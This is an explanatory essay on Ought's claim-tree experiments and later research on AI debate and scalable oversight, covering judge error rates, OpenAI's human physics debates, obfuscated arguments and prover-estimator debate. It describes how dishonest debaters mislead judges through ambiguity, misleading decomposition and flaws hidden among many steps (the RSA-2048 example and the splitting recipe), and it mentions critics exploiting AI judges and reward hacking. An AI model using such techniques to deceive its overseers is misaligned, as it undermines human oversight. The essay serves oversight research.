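In its plans, Ought proposes larger trees more often than any other remedy, since they would allow simpler steps and more indirect evidence. But every added step is another chance to reject a true claim by accident. Suppose that each step of a true argument passes with probability 0.85, independently of the others. A tree with 4.2 steps, the average at depth 2, would then pass 0.85^4.2 = 51% of the time, which is close to the half of true claims that passed in Ought's experiments at this setting. With 30 steps and the same reliability,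 fewer than 1% of true arguments would pass. For half of them to pass, each step would need a reliability of about 0.977.

In other words, the failure rate per step would have to fall from 15% to 2.3%. With 30 steps instead of four, each step would be about seven times smaller, and it would also have to be between six and seven times less likely to fail. Ought hoped to reach depth 5. If every claim had as many subclaims as in this experiment, a full tree of that depth would have about 150 steps, and each would need a reliability of about 0.995 for half the true claims to pass. These figures are somewhat too demanding because they assume that steps fail independently, when an argument that is clear at one step is probably clear at others.

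The same model shows why larger trees would also need to make flaws easier to spot. Suppose that each false tree contains exactly one flawed step and that judges pass sound steps 85% of the time. Nine false positives out of 25 would then mean that the flawed step passed about 61% of the time, and that many false claims failed only because a judge wrongly marked down a sound step. If the false argument had 30 steps and the sound ones passed 97.7% of the time, but the flaw was as hard to spot as before, the procedure would still accept 31% of false claims, compared with 36% in the experiment. If smaller steps also made the flaw so visible that it passed only 10% of the time, the procedure would accept about 5%.

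Larger argument trees keep out lies only if they make the flaws easier to see, and a malicious author has no reason to help with that. In the example of the film banned in China, it would help to add the subclaim that the reviewer was glad about the political statement itself, because the author would then need a quote to support it. A malicious author would leave that subclaim out, so someone else has to be able to demand it. This is another reason to let rebutters use their own words.

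### What the study cannot show about deception

The experts who wrote the claims were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose, and Ought acknowledged that this may have biased them. Staff who want a method to succeed might unintentionally write weaker lies. Ought replied that the mixed results suggest it had not just happened to pick convenient claims. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show how well the judges would do against people who badly wanted to fool them.

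The same person also chose the root claim and built the tree, with instructions to pick claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. A malicious author could therefore choose the falsehood that was easiest to defend, while an expert answering someone else's question might have to defend a much weaker one. This setup also limited the claims to ones that stayed close to the text. Ought warned that the results may not generalize well to claims that require more complex reasoning. The people who built the trees may also have been better at supporting true claims than false ones, which would make the judges look more discerning than they were.

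Every quote was real, so the experiment tested deception by selection, framing and faulty logic, not by invented evidence. The restriction is reasonable when a computer can check quotes against a text, but in many fields the facts themselves are in dispute.

Some judges worked on several steps of the same tree. Ought avoided this when it could, asked participants whether they had seen related material, and excluded their judgments if they had. It also kept anyone from seeing both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree. Any knowledge judges still carried over between steps would matter because the method is supposed to work when no judge has the wider context. There was also more text at depth 2, although some of the extra text was standard wording that carried no information.

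Ought did not pre-register the experiment, meaning it did not commit to a method of analysis before seeing the data. It chose the percentiles and thresholds afterwards, let the number of judgments per step vary, and slightly changed the judges' instructions along the way, though it did not think the new instructions had made a meaningful difference.

### Would judges do better on another subject?

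Shah suggested in the Alignment Newsletter that the low accuracy might be specific to film reviews, which can be roughly checked against Ought's list of causes. Irony, indirect praise and claims of uncertain truth are all common in film criticism. At least one problem of this kind affected eight of the 11 false negatives with listed causes, but only four of the nine false positives.

A clearer subject might not have reversed all 12 of those verdicts, because most of the trees had other problems too. If it had, the judges would have been right on 40 of the 49 trees, or 82%, so Shah's explanation could account for more than half of the errors. Five of the 25 claims they accepted would still have been false, for a precision of 0.80.

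The five remaining false positives came from missing evidence and complex steps, which can occur in any subject. An expert can cite a successful medical trial and omit the patients who dropped out, or skip a case in a mathematical proof. A clearer subject might make such gaps easier to spot but would not remove them. Ambiguity can also persist in clearer subjects, as it did in a separate series of human debates about physics problems.

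In 2022, Ought wrote that its findings had seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the mechanism did not work or a simpler task would have tested it better. In its 2020 report, Ought had suggested starting with something even simpler than film reviews, such as arguments about arithmetic. Researchers could then check whether judges still overlook a missing step when nobody can dispute the right answer.

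## What do the results mean for debate and iterated amplification?

Ought's claim-tree experiment is closer to debate than to iterated amplification, because experts wrote the arguments and the judges only checked them, as in debate. In iterated amplification, a person has to think of the subquestions and combine the answers.

A commenter on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* described the assumptions behind iterated amplification and debate as strong and weak versions of one hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or split it up and combine the subanswers correctly. In the weak version, every correct answer has some tree of subquestions that a person can verify piece by piece, and people never approve a wrong answer when the subanswers are right. Iterated amplification needs the strong version, while debate needs only the weak one and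 debaters who can find the tree.

Ought's judges fell short of even the weak version. In the tree about the film banned in China, they accepted a false conclusion that did not follow from its subclaims. Debate and iterated amplification both depend on people catching that kind of mistake.

### Which findings carry over?

Accidental errors add up under Ought's rule. If each sound step passes 85% of the time, a true claim with four steps survives only about half the time. In a debate, one judge usually sees the whole exchange, and the debaters choose what to contest. If the debate comes down to one of those four steps, the claim survives 85% of the time, provided the dishonest debater can't predict which step the judge will misread. A dishonest debater who can predict it will contest that step, and the judge's average reliability will no longer matter. Debate should therefore suffer less than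 Ought's method from random mistakes, but more from predictable ones.

Iterated amplification has no opponent looking for the judge's weaknesses, but it also has nobody to point out a bad subanswer. Mistakes low in the tree can pass upwards, so Ought's difficulty with accumulating errors applies more directly to amplification than to debate. Ought's 2019 question game tested whether people can devise good subquestions about a text they haven't read, which the claim trees did not, but Ought published no win rate for the game.

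### OpenAI's debates about physics

A team at OpenAI was testing debate with human participants at about the same time. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

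In theory, a much lower rate would be enough for training. If the judge prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy. Disagreement among judges, which made Ought's verdicts fragile, would then matter less, because random errors average out over many debates. But this must hold for every dishonest strategy, and training would tend to find any exception. The team also wanted a target it could check quickly, without large statistical comparisons.

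It tried questions about hidden texts, with judges who saw only limited quotes, but settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because their concepts confuse the judge. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

The early free-text debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so showing one judge the whole exchange was not enough to solve Ought's problem. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. They also broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer.

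The team responded by making debates narrower. Each debater made an argument of two to four claims and raised objections to the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the final round.

This made ambiguity a bigger problem. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part of the argument being challenged, and the honest debater had little room to explain the switch. A judge in Ought's set-up would have even more trouble, because someone who sees only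 one step can't notice that a word has a different meaning in another.

The team's answer was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent that was saved when the opponent made the statement, so the copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the copy gives a consistent definition, the honest debater can attack whichever part that definition makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Developers can save copies of an AI model, but the team had to improvise with people. For example, they proposed that a teammate leave the room and answer later without having seen the rest of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The team reported that it also seemed to help in practice.

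Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a remedy, called meta-debate, for true claims with a misleading implication. Each round includes an extra question about which answer the round's claims support, so the honest debater can dispute the inference without calling any claim false.

Several of the team's remedies correspond to failures in Ought's experiment, although Ought did not try them.

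| Problem in Ought's experiment | OpenAI's remedy | Likely benefit for Ought |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion does not follow from the subclaims | Meta-debate | High: the rebutter could explain the gap instead of having to find a quote |
| Quotes are ambiguous or figurative | Cross-examination | Partial: it can pin down what the expert means, but not what the reviewer meant |
| The truth of the root claim is unclear | A neutral person who rules on what the question means | Partial: careful readers may still disagree about a review |
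| Judges are careless or disagree | A screening test for attention and critical reasoning | Uncertain: careful judges can also disagree |

In the high-school activists example, a rebutter could have asked the expert which passage mentioned a school. The expert would then have had to quote one or admit there was none.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

None of these remedies solves the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a large, flawed argument for a false conclusion without either side being able to locate the flaw. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one.

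They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The debate is over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater uses a test that shows a number is composite without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They thought the obfuscated arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell from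 honest ones.

They also gave a general recipe, which starts with a false claim F and a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater asserts A, and also asserts that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but neither debater knows which. Splitting both in a similar way gives four assertions, and ten rounds of splitting give 1,024, of which still only one is false. A judge who checked 100 of them at random without making a mistake would have less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

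In a debate, the honest debater has to choose a path through such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debate will probably end on a true statement, which the judge will correctly call true, and the dishonest debater will win. The equivalent in iterated amplification is splitting a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, people can't always tell such a tree of subquestions from a good one without unpacking all of it. Good judgement at every step is therefore necessary but not sufficient for both proposals.

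Rejecting every long argument would be safe but would also exclude honest ones. Barnes and Christiano gave two honest argument trees for their physics questions. In one, less than half of the tree had about 30 nodes, and the debaters' largest disagreement at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. Ought's judges could not have made such fine distinctions, because their credences for the same step varied widely.

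Ought's experiment was too small for this problem to arise. Judges checked every step, and the rebutter, who had read the review, could usually work out what was wrong. When people can check every step, they have little need for debate, because both sides can write out their full arguments.

### Why Ought stopped

Ought ended the experiments in late 2019 without trying the larger trees it had proposed. It then built Elicit, first as a tool for forecasters and later as an AI research assistant. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about alignment, later commented on Evans's post announcing the results to ask whether it had been the final update. He thought the experiments did not seem very conclusive and wanted to know what the lack of further updates implied about whether such schemes were viable.

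In Ought's *AMA*, a public question session in August 2022, Stuhlmüller wrote that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. Ought could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts, and it had no clear use in mind to help it choose between them until it had a product. He suspected that many alignment researchers underrate how hard it is to choose a task.

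Ought continued to pursue factored cognition and built Elicit around the idea. For example, to find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, a system could check separately whether the participants and the researchers knew who was getting the treatment. It could then break these questions down until a model only has to check a single paragraph for mention of a placebo. But this is mostly factored generation, and no malicious expert is trying to mislead anyone, so Elicit could succeed even if factored evaluation fails against deception.

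Ought had also chosen tests whose failure would not refute factored cognition. If a small group of people had reliably exposed skilled deceivers, that would have strongly supported a safety case. Their failure to do so leaves open whether much larger trees, better strategies or automated help would work, so the mixed results should lower confidence in factored cognition only modestly. But such tests can produce disappointing results for years without showing whether the idea is wrong. Stuhlmüller later asked, similarly, whether negative results from short debates come from giving supervisors so little context or from the particular ways in which people interacted with the models.

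### Arguments that can survive a mistake

Newer work on debate tries to beat obfuscated arguments without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed the following procedure:

1. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or right.
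4. The debate continues on that subclaim. The judge checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from round to round, and finally judges one small claim directly.

The estimator can admit that it doesn't know where the mistake is. In the RSA example, it could assign a 50% probability to the claim that there is no factor below X. A prover who doesn't know the factors can't tell whether this is too high or too low, and so gains nothing on average. The researchers proved that an honest estimator can achieve this result with computing power not much greater than the prover's.

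The estimator can use the same tactic against some true arguments. Suppose a sound proof needs all of its 1,000 steps. An estimator who gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, can give the conclusion only a 37% chance, although each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability.) The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. Like Ought, the researchers would rather reject some true claims than accept false ones.

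Independent evidence can make an argument stable. If a claim has three independent pieces of support, each 90% likely to hold, and any two are enough, the conclusion is 97% likely. Ought's weakest-link rule could not take this redundancy into account. Some of the true claims in the experiments might have survived if the experts had written redundant arguments and the rule had allowed for them.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the proofs but did not think they should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also did not think the protocol solved her original examples, and she thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her assessment. It is still unclear how many real questions have stable arguments.

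*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explained why independence is hard to achieve. Ten research papers might each suggest that an AI model is not secretly pursuing its own goals, but if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they can all be wrong. Existing protocols have no good way to account for this when they combine judgements. Similarly, three quotes from one sarcastic paragraph of a film review can look like three pieces of evidence, but a judge who misses the sarcasm will misread them all.

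Bowkis and colleagues also doubted that splitting a hard problem always produces pieces that one person can judge correctly. Experts may disagree about some pieces, as Ought's judges did. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Ought's comparison of depth 1 and depth 2 was too small to show whether that was true of its reviews.

### Splitting up judgement among AI models

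AI judges have benefited from a different kind of division. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had models grade a research submission against 116 criteria. They measured agreement with human experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.604 when one model graded all the criteria at once, and 0.789 when they divided the criteria among separate runs of the model. Giving the single model as much computation as the separate runs used in total did not improve its agreement. The gain from dividing the criteria vanished on tasks where each check was easy. Dividing them also generally made the judges harder to mislead.

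Each of these judges could still read the whole submission, so the result supports giving each judge fewer decisions, but not Ought's practice of withholding context. Groups of 32 criteria produced a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion at a time, so smaller groups were not always better.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives more direct evidence on missing context. AI judges looked for errors in answers, with or without the source material. A stronger model without the source did worse than a weaker one that had it. Without the source, the judges marked 73–80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25–57% when they could see it. Ought's human judges tended to believe too much instead, so people may not make the same mistakes as the models. But both human and AI judges will struggle with a distinction that the supplied text does not reveal.

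Letting critics write more may make it easier for them to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models through debate with an AI judge. Limits of up to 150 words stopped critics from exploiting the judge, but left them less room to explain subtle errors. Ought's rebutters had 200 characters, or roughly 35 words.

### People judging debates since Ought

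*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the closest successor to Ought's question game with human participants. Members of New York University's debate team argued about short stories that, like the texts in Ought's game, were hidden from the judge. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that may be wrong. Michael cautioned that the experiment covered only one domain.

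Two more recent studies used no hidden text and looked at what judges already believed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately with debates between AI models than with consultancy. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time. In a study with 507 participants, Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Discussing the debate with other judges afterwards did not help further.

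Their data are also relevant to Ought's preference for precision. When they kept only judgements made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but this discarded nearly three-quarters of the judgements. Accuracy was still well short of OpenAI's 90% target. Neither study tested Ought's combination of a hidden text and judges who each see a single step.
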